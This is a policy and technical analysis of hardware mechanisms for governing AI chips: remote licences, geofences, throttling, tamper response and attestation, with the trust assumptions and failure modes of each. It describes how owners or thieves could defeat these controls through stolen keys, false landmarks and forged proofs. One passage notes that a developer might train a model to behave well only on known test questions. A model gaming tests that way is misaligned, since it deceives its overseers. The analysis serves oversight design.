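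A certificate obtained as soon as a training run finishes also reveals when the run ended. A single certificate covering every job, obtained at the end of each month, would hide the date.

The owner is likely to lose more privacy from a failed check than from a pass, because the regulator may ask for an explanation and then for access to records that the certificate was supposed to keep private. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could contest a false alarm without revealing the real job by constructing a small, harmless job that sets off the same alarm. This would show that the checker makes mistakes, though not that it made one in the disputed case.

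### Who controls the checker

All these methods except network limits let a program or inspector see the private job. The owner must trust the checker to release only the agreed conclusion, and the regulator must trust it not to approve everything.

Neither the developer nor the regulator would want the other to write the program alone. They could use a program that both have read, but a developer who has studied every test can look for ways around it, or train a model to behave well only on those questions. The regulator may therefore want to keep some tests secret. They could run a secret test inside an outer program that both have approved. The outer program might let the test send questions to a model but not read its weights, and release only a pass or a fail.

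A fixed program may also miss a form of cheating that its designers didn't foresee. Human inspectors can adapt their questions as they learn more, but they would remember what they saw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using an AI agent instead, because the parties could erase its memory afterward. In 2025 it was unclear when agents would be capable enough. They have since improved greatly at such technical work, and finding an agent that both sides trust may now be the harder problem.

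The parties must also agree on who can change the program later. A workload certificate that includes the program's hash at least shows which version did the checking. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if *k* out of *n* named parties have signed it. If four out of five governments had to sign, no single government could add a spying function, and any two could block a change.

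This protection is limited because an update can also change the rules for approving updates. Four governments could remove the fifth or lower the number of signatures required. The original idea for flexHEG was to prevent such changes by permanently restricting what any update could do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably not feasible, at least in early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect them.

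If the system only proves how a chip was used, owners can decide whether to install an update. The certificate shows which rules the checker applied, and a regulator can refuse a certificate based on an old version. Making updates compulsory requires more control over the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using an operating licence that also specifies the oldest acceptable version, so that a chip with outdated rules would stop working.

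## How would a remote off switch work, and how does it differ from attestation?

An off switch can work with much less information than the proofs described so far, because whoever controls it only has to identify a chip and then send it a message or withhold one.

The main designs differ in how directly an outsider controls the chip. They range from an order to stop to an enclosure that reacts to tampering without receiving any message.

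| Design | What the chip must receive | Who decides | If the chip loses contact | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stop command | A valid order to stop | Whoever holds the command key | It keeps running | Yes, with an order to restart |
| Expiring licence | A new licence before the old one runs out | Whoever holds the licence key | It stops when the licence runs out | Yes, with a new licence |
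| Geofence | Prompt replies from a landmark | The landmarks' operators | It stops or slows down | Yes, once replies resume |
| Job rules | A set of rules, and perhaps updates | The parties whose signatures the chip accepts | The current rules stay in force unless they expire | Yes, with new rules |
| Tamper response | Nothing | Nobody; sensors set it off | Nothing changes | Perhaps for erased keys, but not for blown fuses |

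### A signed stop command

An authority could sign an order to stop a particular chip, and the chip would halt after checking the signature. The order would need to include a counter or a nonce from the chip, so nobody could replay it after a restart.

The owner can defeat this design by keeping the stop command from reaching the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. A stop command would therefore give an authority immediate power over honest owners, whose machines are online at known addresses, but very little over smugglers.

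### An expiring licence

A licence reverses the default, so the chip stops unless a message arrives. Petrie compares this to a deadman's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licensing as the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, because the owner ultimately controls which messages reach the chip.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version that a chipmaker could add through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file,

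*L* = (*id*, *j*, *a*, *s*), where *s* = Sign(*sk*, *id* ‖ *j* ‖ *a*).

Here *id* identifies one chip, *j* is the licence's number, *a* is the number of clock cycles it allows, and *sk* is the regulator's private key. The chip uses the file as follows:

1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that *id* is its own, that *j* is higher than any number it has already used, that *a* is plausible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
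3. It records *j*, so that nobody can use the licence again, and sets a meter to *a*.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about a week.

The chip doesn't have to be online for any of this. An owner could email the regulator a list of chips, receive the licences as files and carry them into an air-gapped site.

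How often the chip needs a new licence depends partly on its memory. Petrie suggests recording used licences in the same kind of one-way memory that prevents owners from reinstalling old firmware, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. If each licence uses one bit, 30-day licences would need about 60 bits over five years, and daily licences more than 1,800. Restarts would use more bits, because a chip in this design loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off.

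Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from firmware into the chip's circuits, where it is harder to remove. Thousands of small "security blocks" each generate a nonce, wait for a licence issued in response, and control a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. To remove the switch, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Having many blocks does not prevent misuse of the switch, because they can all accept licences from the same issuer.

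#### Who holds the key

Petrie's 2024 paper recommends that a regulator sign the licences and the chipmaker only distribute them, since a chipmaker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. But the chipmaker would still have a lot of power, because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key and could issue new firmware with a different key.

The 2025 design removes that power by fixing the public key in the circuit. But if someone destroyed every copy of the matching private key, nobody could issue another licence and the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places.

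#### What a licence doesn't detect

A licence identifies a chip but doesn't specify where it is. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the shell company could have applied for licences for its 2,400 chips and emailed the files to China. The chips would have kept working until someone noticed they were missing and told the issuer. Licensing therefore depends on another way of detecting missing chips, such as inspections or location checks.

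### When the licence issuer fails

Suppose that a data center has 10,000 chips on 30-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly over the month. It needs

10,000 / 30 ≈ 333 renewals a day.

If the issuer's servers fail for ten days, another 333 chips stop each day. By the end, about 3,333 are idle, a third of the site. The operator has lost about 16,700 chip-days (333 × 10² / 2), or 400,000 chip-hours.

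The damage could begin well before a third of the chips are idle. If a training run uses all 10,000 chips, the first expiries could interrupt it on the first day, unless the operator has spare chips or software that can continue without the missing ones.

Owners can protect themselves by fetching the next licence early. If they do so *b* days before the current one runs out, and each licence lasts *T* days, a failure of *D* days idles a fraction

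(*D* − *b*) / *T*

of the chips, or none if *D* is less than *b*. With *b* = 10, the ten-day failure does no harm. But if the authority decides to cut off a chip, that chip will now run for another 25 days on average instead of 15. Any reserve that protects honest owners from an outage also gives smugglers more time.

A reserve may not survive a power cut. In the main version of Petrie's 2025 design, every block restarts with an allowance of zero and generates a new nonce, so a licence obtained before the power cut no longer works. If the data center lost power while the issuer was down, all 10,000 chips could stay off until the issuer recovered. Petrie suggests satellite links or physically transporting the files as emergency options, which would get around a broken network but not a failure of the issuer.

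Sharing the key among several signers can make it harder to steal and the issuer more reliable. If each of five signers is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, and any four can approve a licence, renewals will fail only about 0.1% of the time. If all five have to sign, renewals will fail 4.9% of the time. These figures cover technical faults, but two allied governments might also refuse to sign on the same day for the same reason, and chips would then start to run out of licences.

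### Geofencing and throttling

A geofence makes a chip's operation depend on a location check. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to attest to their location to function at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar feature that would deactivate or limit a chip that moved to an unauthorized area.

The chip could do the timing itself, by sending a nonce to a trusted landmark and measuring how long the signed answer takes, so it wouldn't have to tell anyone where it was. But the landmark's operator could stop a chip in a permitted country by not answering it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests making the chip's requests anonymous so that the operator can't single out one owner, though the operator could still ignore all anonymous requests. The chip would be better protected if it accepted answers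 from landmarks run by several governments.

A smuggler with a stolen landmark key could defeat the fence by setting up a false landmark next to the chips in Shanghai.

False alarms also do much more harm with a geofence than with an ordinary location check. If a chip is where it should be but has a slow connection, a false alarm in an ordinary check would prompt a question from the regulator, whereas a geofence would stop the chip working. The stricter timing rule that IAPS considered might fail correctly located chips more than half the time, so it would be unusable for a geofence.

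Slowing the chip down would limit the harm from such mistakes. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a GPU whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that the idea is commercially workable.

Throttling can also be milder. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100 with parts of its memory system restricted. Cutting the capacity of a cache (fast memory near the processor) to one eighth made the main calculation for reading a prompt up to 80% slower, but the chip generated answers at almost the same speed. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the generation of answers instead. These tests covered running language models, so they don't show how much the same restrictions would slow training.

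Cutting the speed of the 2,400 smuggled chips by 80% would leave the equivalent of 480 chips working at full speed, and cutting it by 99% would leave the equivalent of 24. The 80% cut would give an honest owner some service if their chips were slowed by mistake, but it would also leave a smuggler with a useful cluster.

Ma and Forzani prefer throttling partly because a full shutdown disrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. Throttling reduces the damage but is still a single point of failure, because anyone who stole the key that triggers throttling could slow every chip at once.

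### Blocking forbidden jobs

A chip could instead run normally but block particular jobs. In the flexHEG design, a second processor sealed in beside the AI chip could stop any operation that would take a training run over an agreed limit. Nobody outside would need to send an order or learn about the attempt.

In 2021, NVIDIA sold some gaming GPUs with a simpler rule of this kind, which restricted cryptocurrency mining. Petrie notes in a 2024 paper that a licence would probably be easier to build, because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

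Job rules give outsiders less control over individual owners because everyone normally has the same rules. But whoever can change the rules could add one that blocks nearly everything, and this risk grows if updates are compulsory. The flexHEG proposal includes an option to block any chip that hasn't installed an update for, say, three months, which would make the update service work much like a licence issuer.

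*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes two ways to limit this power. One is a baseline set of rules that would apply once a chip's licence or rules had expired. The baseline might always allow small clusters, for instance, or workloads that authorities had already approved as safe. In an outage, the owner would then lose only some uses of the chip. However, designers would have to get the baseline right at the start, because they couldn't reliably force owners to accept a correction later.

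The other is a binding commitment. An owner chooses a rule that even they can't remove for a fixed period, and the chip can prove to others that the rule is in force. Two rival governments could each commit their own chips on condition that the other did the same. The chips would enforce the rule, and neither government would control the other's chips.

### Tamper response

Tamper response operates without outside control. Sensors inside a sealed enclosure watch for intrusion, perhaps by measuring the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in its walls. If someone drills through the mesh, the reading changes and triggers the tamper-response circuit, which uses a battery if the power is off. In flexHEG, this circuit would be separate from the processor that receives messages, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

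The mildest response is to erase the chip's secret keys. The chip can still calculate but can no longer sign a proof or decrypt stored data. The manufacturer might be able to inspect the chip and issue new keys.

A stronger response ruins the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- Large capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical circuits.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently, could leave the chip unable to function.
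- A small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy components on the chip's surface.

How a chip should respond to tampering depends on what it has to guarantee. Petrie and Aarne argue that for proofs about past use, it is enough that an inspector can find evidence of tampering. A guarantee about future use requires more than evidence, because an owner could otherwise break the seal openly and start the forbidden job. The destructive options are therefore mainly for enforcement, whereas erasing the keys also protects attestation.

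Both responses can go wrong, through sabotage or by accident. *Provably safe systems* (2023) warns that destructive elements could be used to deny service. A hostile employee with a drill could ruin a rack of chips without knowing any secret. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a 10,000-chip site would lose ten chips a year.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring designs that need no battery. The chip would derive its key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure would change the measurements and make the key unrecoverable. According to Petrie and Aarne, deriving the key might take seconds, which would be too slow to counter some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

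### How these differ from attestation

Attestation uses much of the same hardware as an off switch, but it fails in a different way.

| | Attestation | Stop command | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main direction of information | Chip to verifier | Authority to chip | Authority to chip, sometimes after a request |
| Who acts on the outcome | The relying party | The chip | The chip |
| If the service fails | The chip runs, but nobody can confirm its state | The chip runs | The chip eventually stops |
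| If someone steals the key | False proofs | The thief can stop chips | The thief can keep barred chips running |

A geofence fails in much the same way as a licence. Job rules and tamper response are less similar, because the chip acts on something it observes locally. Someone who stole enough of the keys for updating job rules could lift the restrictions or block legitimate work, but tamper response doesn't depend on an outside key.

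Off switches are not all equally useful to hackers, as the last row of the table shows. Someone who steals the key to a stop command can use it to cause an outage, while a stolen licence key is mainly useful for avoiding one. To stop chips that need a licence, a saboteur would do better to destroy the licence key or attack the issuer's servers.

In Petrie's 2024 design, a thief with the key for issuing licences could use it to disable chips. A chip accepts only licences with higher numbers than those it has already used, so the thief could issue one that has the highest possible number and allows only a few seconds of use. If the thief got that licence onto a chip, the chip would reject every genuine licence afterward. The firmware could prevent this by limiting how far the number can jump from one licence to the next.

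#### More private, but more coercive

An off switch can disclose less than an attestation report, which reveals at least something about the firmware. A stop command carries no data about the workload, and a licence request needs to include only the chip's identity. An authority could even send licences on a fixed schedule, without learning whether the chips were on.

Petrie's 2025 design sends out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, and Petrie acknowledges that this could worry the operators of air-gapped sites. Random-looking numbers could in principle conceal stolen information. If 10,000 chips each sent 10 kilobytes a day, a malicious design could leak a 200-gigabyte model in about five and a half years. The more realistic risk is the theft of something smaller, such as an encryption key.

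Job rules do require access to the workload, but only inside the enclosure.

Privacy does not protect the owner from losing the use of the chip. An authority that knows nothing about a company's work can still refuse to renew its licences, for example to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. By contrast, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that chips set up only to verify claims would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. This is a fair description of what the chip itself does, but a state could still punish owners who refused to provide proof.

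The issuer could also make the process less private by asking for more information. In Petrie's 2024 proposal, an application might include the owner's identity, the chip's location and its intended use. An owner whose chips were about to stop working could not easily withhold these details.

### When attestation becomes an off switch

A chip can have no kill switch and still depend on a regular pass to be useful. This can happen in several ways.

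In a 2024 paper, Petrie worries that owners could stockpile licences to keep chips running after a regulator stopped issuing them. He suggests requiring a chip to attest that it has used its earlier licences before it receives more. Petrie and Aarne would go further and make renewal depend on auditors receiving evidence that the owner had followed the agreed rules. In either case, a chip that couldn't attest would run only until its last licence expired.

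One version of flexHEG requires each chip's second processor to get permission from an outside system before exchanging data with other chips. A chip without permission could still work alone but would be useless for training a large model. An ordinary cloud company could produce a similar result by disconnecting any machine that failed its check, although the owner could then move the machine to another network.

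CNAS's 2024 proposal included a security module that would stop a chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date. If the manufacturer gave updates only to chips that passed attestation, a chip that failed would eventually stop working.

**Models.** A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. A chip that lost its approval could no longer run that model but could still run others.

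To tell whether an attestation system is also an off switch, owners should ask what the chip can still do if every outside service stops responding. If the chip can carry on with all its usual work, the system only provides evidence. If it gradually loses functions, someone can switch it off by withholding a pass, even if they never send a shutdown command.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends periodic licence renewal with offline checks instead of constant attestation. A chip would then depend less on its connection, but an expired licence could still slow it down or shut it off.

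### The dispute over the H20

China summoned NVIDIA over the H20 on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume selling the chip there. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies" in NVIDIA's chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Heise's *Nvidia's response to China* noted that the regulator didn't name the experts.

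NVIDIA had a lot at stake when it denied the charge, since it expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply that argued nobody should build such controls.

Reber argued mainly that kill switches are "single points of failure". Good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system, but a kill switch deliberately creates such a flaw. He also cited the Clipper chip. The US government planned to hold copies of its keys in escrow, and Reber argued that this access made users distrust the system.

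Reber rejected a comparison between a GPU kill switch and the features that let owners locate or erase their phones remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them. He compared the kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps "a remote control for the parking brake".

The denial didn't restore Beijing's confidence, at least in public. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. China also had commercial and political reasons to discourage purchases, so this doesn't show that the regulator believed its own accusation.

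Even if NVIDIA's denial is true, a buyer may still have reason to worry. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year, and said the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. The H20 is a modified H100. A Chinese company could decline a licensing update, but it might then miss security fixes too. The buyer therefore depends on what NVIDIA, or a government with power over NVIDIA, decides later.

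### Why some people still want a switch

Attestation and location checks can reveal that someone has smuggled a chip, but they can't bring it back. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

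Suppose the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case were new and would last five years, and the authorities learned of them as soon as they reached China. Without an off switch, the chips could provide about 105 million chip-hours of computing, compared with at most 1.7 million under 30-day licences with no stockpile. The smuggler would also find it harder to sell chips that might stop working within a month.

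An off switch could matter even more against users who don't fear punishment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the examples of terrorists, who may not care about punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. Petrie also imagines an emergency in which a developer discovers that a common training method produces dangerous systems. Regulators could then delay new licences for everyone while they investigated.

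These arguments apply mainly to chips that have not yet been sold. Petrie suggests encouraging existing owners to install licensing firmware by making it a condition of their warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, but neither incentive would persuade a smuggler. Millions of powerful chips have already been sold without the mechanism, and they will remain useful for years.

An emergency stop would be most effective with short licences and no reserves, but an ordinary outage would also do the most damage under those conditions.

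### Which objections also apply to attestation?

Attestation has single points of failure too. Many owners rely on NVIDIA's verification service, and someone who stole the key that certifies NVIDIA's devices could create false identities for any number of chips. But if the service fails, the chips keep running. The objection about single points of failure is therefore much stronger against a licence, unless access to something essential depends on the attestation result.

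Attestation and a stop command both add code that could contain flaws, which an attacker might use to take over a chip. A stop command adds a further risk because an attacker would also want to use its intended function, switching off chips.

The Clipper comparison fits less well than NVIDIA suggests. Clipper's escrowed keys gave access to private content, whereas stealing a licence key would reveal nothing about anyone's workload. In this respect, Clipper is closer to a checking program that reads a tenant's data to produce a workload certificate. The comparison is more convincing as a warning about central keys and lost trust. That warning applies to off switches and, to a lesser degree, to attestation.

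NVIDIA also lists uses of its GPUs where a sudden stop could endanger people, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. This is a good reason not to put kill switches in every GPU. The argument is weaker against proposals such as CNAS's, which would apply mainly to specialized data center chips. Even then, a hospital could depend on an AI service that runs on those chips.

The objection about consent does apply to compulsory attestation. Reber defended monitoring software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent", but a cloud company can't freely consent if it needs the software to obtain chips. The chip is also designed to keep its attestation key out of the owner's control.

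Removing the off switch would not fully answer the objection about trust either. China's regulator complained about both tracking and remote shutdown, and a chip that could prove its location but had no off switch would address only the complaint about shutdown.

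## What has to be trusted for the proof to hold?

To conclude from a passing attestation report that a particular chip is running safe firmware, a regulator has to make at least five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The private key has never left the chip | Anyone with a copy can sign reports in that chip's name, from anywhere |
| The manufacturer certifies only genuine chips | Chips that don't exist can pass, in any number |
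| The reference values describe safe firmware | Every chip passes with the same flaw or hidden function |
| The code that the chip measured is the code it runs | The report is genuine but describes the wrong software |
| The verifier reports honestly | An altered chip can pass and a good one can fail, whatever the evidence shows |

The manufacturer's certification key is a far more valuable target than the key in any one GPU. A thief who copies a GPU's key gains only one identity, but someone who can certify new keys could create any number of them. Gloria Z points out that this person could produce valid reports with any measurements they liked, without having a chip at all. The certification key is easier to guard, though, because the manufacturer can keep it in a vault, whereas a GPU's key goes wherever the GPU is sold.

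The assumption about measured code has better technical support than most. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes hardware that stops anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. NVIDIA also lists measurements beyond startup, covering hardware settings, states that change during operation and the small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU.

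It is hard to know whether the list of measurements is complete. A setting that nobody measures can change what a program does without changing any hash. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that incomplete measurement is a source of vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's list also includes "signed opaque data", proprietary structures that an outsider can compare with a reference value but can't interpret.

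### One company in several roles

NVIDIA designs the GPU and signs its firmware. It also runs the certificate system for its devices, publishes the reference values and operates the verifier that signs the result.

For many customers this is convenient and fairly safe. NVIDIA knows better than anyone what its firmware should look like, and a cloud company worried about criminals has little reason to suspect the manufacturer. But the checks aren't independent. If NVIDIA approved harmful firmware, by mistake or under government pressure, it would also publish the matching reference values, and its verifier would correctly report a match.

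The verifier runs in what NVIDIA calls a "secure, attested enclave", which should make it hard for an intruder or the cloud host to alter its results. The enclave offers much less assurance to someone who distrusts NVIDIA, because NVIDIA supplies the software inside.

An American export authority can probably accept this arrangement, since NVIDIA is subject to American law. It might still want its own copy of the evidence, because NVIDIA would be reporting on its own customers. China's regulator is in a different position. The accusation in the H20 dispute was about NVIDIA's own intentions, so a pass would not have settled it, because it would have confirmed only that the chip was running the firmware NVIDIA intended.

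Changing the verifier helps only with the assumption that the verifier is honest. Intel offers a local verifier for GPU evidence, but like NVIDIA's own local verifier, it still gets its reference data from NVIDIA. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for an international treaty to rely only on hardware vendors from one country, and adding Intel wouldn't change that because both companies are American.

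NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the company's own cloud verifier "Highest" for security and the two customer-run alternatives "High". A buyer who distrusts NVIDIA would probably reverse the order, because NVIDIA seems to be comparing only how well each option resists outside attackers.

The buyer also needs continued access to NVIDIA's services. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that from August 15 users would need a key from an NVIDIA account to reach the verifier, the reference values and the certificate records. Intel's June 2026 guide still treats the key as optional for the verifier, but warns that NVIDIA doesn't guarantee the service without one. A company that lost its account could keep running its GPUs, but might struggle to prove anything about them to others.

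### A cooperative owner and a hostile one

A cloud company that installs Fleet Intelligence by choice wants to know if someone has tampered with its GPUs. It locks the building, vets the technicians and investigates failed checks. It is usually worried about someone attacking remotely through software.

If the owner wants to deceive a regulator, the building and locks that would otherwise keep attackers out protect the attacker instead. The owner can take a GPU out of service for months, hire specialists to work on it and ruin several spares before succeeding, and no alarm will go off because the owner controls the alarms. Gloria Z notes that a government owner may also have large intelligence services and leverage over the hardware vendors.

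NVIDIA's confidential computing falls somewhere between these cases. It treats the data center's operator as a possible adversary, but Nertney and Mandakolathur put only software attacks, "basic physical attacks", replays of old data and rollbacks to older software in scope, and they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". A tenant who fears a dishonest administrator may find this acceptable, but a treaty inspector would have to worry mainly about the sophisticated physical attacks.

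Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat protected environments on AMD and Intel server processors. Both companies responded that their products are not meant to resist such attacks, AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no fix.

This also affects NVIDIA's customers, because its confidential computing mode needs a host processor from AMD or Intel, and a tenant's data is only as safe as the weaker of the two chips. The basic firmware check is less exposed, because the host only passes on the GPU's signed report. Workload certificates depend more on the host, because the checking program would usually run at least partly on it.

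The manufacturers' position is understandable, since most cloud customers wouldn't pay much more for protection against a foreign intelligence service. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little from such protection, but she still expects commercial demand for private AI services to pay for much of what governments need, such as software that outsiders can audit. That seems plausible for software, but governments would probably have to fund the physical protection themselves or require it by law.

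### What certification requires

Buyers can get some outside assurance from FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for hardware and software that handles secret keys. US and Canadian agencies run the testing program together, and US federal agencies must buy validated products when they use cryptography to protect sensitive data. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarizes the physical requirements for each of the standard's security levels.

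| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence, and nobody can see critical parts from outside |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings, detects tampering at covers and doors, and erases unprotected secrets in response |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

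According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 has reached Level 2. It probably did so around the end of July 2026, judging by the dates that atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* gives for certificates with nearby numbers. By then the H100 was two generations old. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that a security module for NVIDIA's newer Vera processor entered review in September 2026.

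Level 2 is a modest standard for a chip held by a hostile owner. It requires that tampering leave a mark, but not that the chip detect the tampering or respond to it. The mark is useful only if someone inspects the chip, which a remote verifier can't do.

Products that companies buy specifically to guard keys are often validated at a higher level. Entrust's nShield 5s, for example, is validated at Level 3, according to sec-certs' *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module*. But its certificate lists "non-invasive security", which concerns attacks that don't involve opening the device, as not applicable. So a higher level doesn't mean that testers have tried every attack a government laboratory might.

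The validation is also limited to a defined cryptographic module, which may be a small part of the machine, and doesn't include a search for back doors in the rest of the firmware. A certificate from a program that the US government helps to run is also unlikely to reassure a buyer who fears that government.

### Revocation and seals

NVIDIA can revoke firmware and drivers, as well as the certificates of leaked keys. In its troubleshooting guide, NVIDIA tells users of a revoked version to switch to another. It can also place a certificate on temporary hold, which adds a warning to the attestation result.

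Revocation matters a great deal because the certificates last so long. In a sample result that Intel published, the GPU's certificate expires on December 31, 9999, so a stolen key that nobody reported would in effect never expire.

Revoking a leaked key also penalizes the chip's current owner, who may not have leaked it. That may be tolerable for one GPU. But if researchers found a flaw that exposed the keys of an entire generation, NVIDIA would have to choose between accepting signatures that might be forged and rejecting every honest owner's chips at once.

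To address the theft itself, the manufacturer or an inspector could seal each server in a tamper-evident case, which shows any attempt to open it. A stronger version could also erase the keys when someone tries. The seal has to go on before the owner has time alone with the chip, which is a problem for the millions of chips already in use. Someone also has to check the seal. FIPS 140-3 requires uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable seals only at Level 3 and above, and without them an owner could open the case and put on a new seal of the same kind.

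It isn't clear how long any enclosure would hold out against a government. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that engineers still have to design and manufacture suitable tamper-proof server enclosures.

### Open designs and additional certifiers

Seals protect a regulator from the owner, but they don't help an owner who distrusts the manufacturer. Publishing the design would help that owner. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and "difficult to inspect". The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could test it.

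OpenTitan and Caliptra are open alternatives for the root of trust, the part that matters most. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. A manufacturer could build one into an AI chip while keeping the arithmetic circuits secret. Outsiders could then check how the chip stores its key and measures its firmware.

Reviewers would still have to trust that the factory built the chip to the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests scanning a finished chip's layout and comparing it with that design, but lists this as a research problem. An open root of trust also wouldn't reveal what the closed firmware does after the chip has measured it. To find out, reviewers would need the source code and a way to confirm that it compiles to firmware with the same hash.

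Certification is easier to share. Suppose that NVIDIA and an agency in the buyer's country each certified a separate key in every chip, and that a valid report had to be signed with both keys. NVIDIA could no longer fake a report from a nonexistent chip by itself, and neither could the agency. If each had a 1% chance of losing control of its certification key in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of both losing control in the same year would be 0.01%.

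This protects against a dishonest or careless certifier, but not against someone who breaks into the chip, because both keys would be inside the same package and an attacker who could extract one could probably extract the other. Each certifier would also need access to the chips before delivery and a way to check that they were genuine.

Gloria Z mentions another possibility, the physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations. The manufacturer then doesn't have to generate a key and put it into the chip. But someone still has to record which identities belong to genuine chips, so the verifier has to trust whoever keeps that list.

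Rival governments could also rely less on the AI chip's own security by attaching separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes, though the devices would then need guarding.

### Inspecting 300 chips

An inspector can test several of these assumptions at once by examining real chips. The calculation is the same as for missing chips. If an owner has altered 1% of a large fleet and the inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

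1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The sample size needed depends mainly on how small a noncompliant share of the fleet the inspector wants to be able to catch. The size of the fleet makes little difference. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 10,000, which makes sampling especially attractive for large operators.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
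|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

In a fleet of a million chips, 0.1% is still 1,000 chips, so a very large operator may need the bigger sample after all.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes every altered chip. If a skilled attacker leaves so little trace that the inspector recognizes only half of the altered chips, 300 inspections have a 78% chance of finding one, and it takes about 600 to restore the chance to 95%. A quick look at a seal will miss more than a laboratory examination, but a laboratory may have to destroy the chip. At an assumed $30,000 each, destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million. An inspector could reasonably check all 300 seals and send only a few chips to the laboratory, but would be less certain about the rest.

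As with other inspections, the owner must not learn in advance which chips the inspector will choose.

Buyers could also sample chips to check for tampering by the manufacturer. If every chip had the same hidden circuit, examining one would be enough to find it, provided the examiner knew what the chip should look like. If the manufacturer altered only the chips for one country, a worldwide sample would be less likely to catch it, so that country would do better to sample its own deliveries.

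### A forged proof and a stolen disable key

If someone forges a proof, every machine keeps running and the regulator believes something false. Suppose a smuggler uses copied keys to make 100 chips in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. The smuggler gains 72,000 chip-hours a month, and nobody else notices any change. The deception can go on for years, and when it ends, the regulator has to reconsider every decision that relied on the false location reports.

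False assurance can also harm a tenant immediately. A confidential-computing customer that relies on a forged attestation may hand its model's weights to the person it was trying to keep out, and revoking the key afterward won't get them back.

Someone who steals the key to a stop command can cause damage that everyone sees at once. Halting 10,000 chips for three days would deprive their owners of 720,000 chip-hours and interrupt any services that depended on them.

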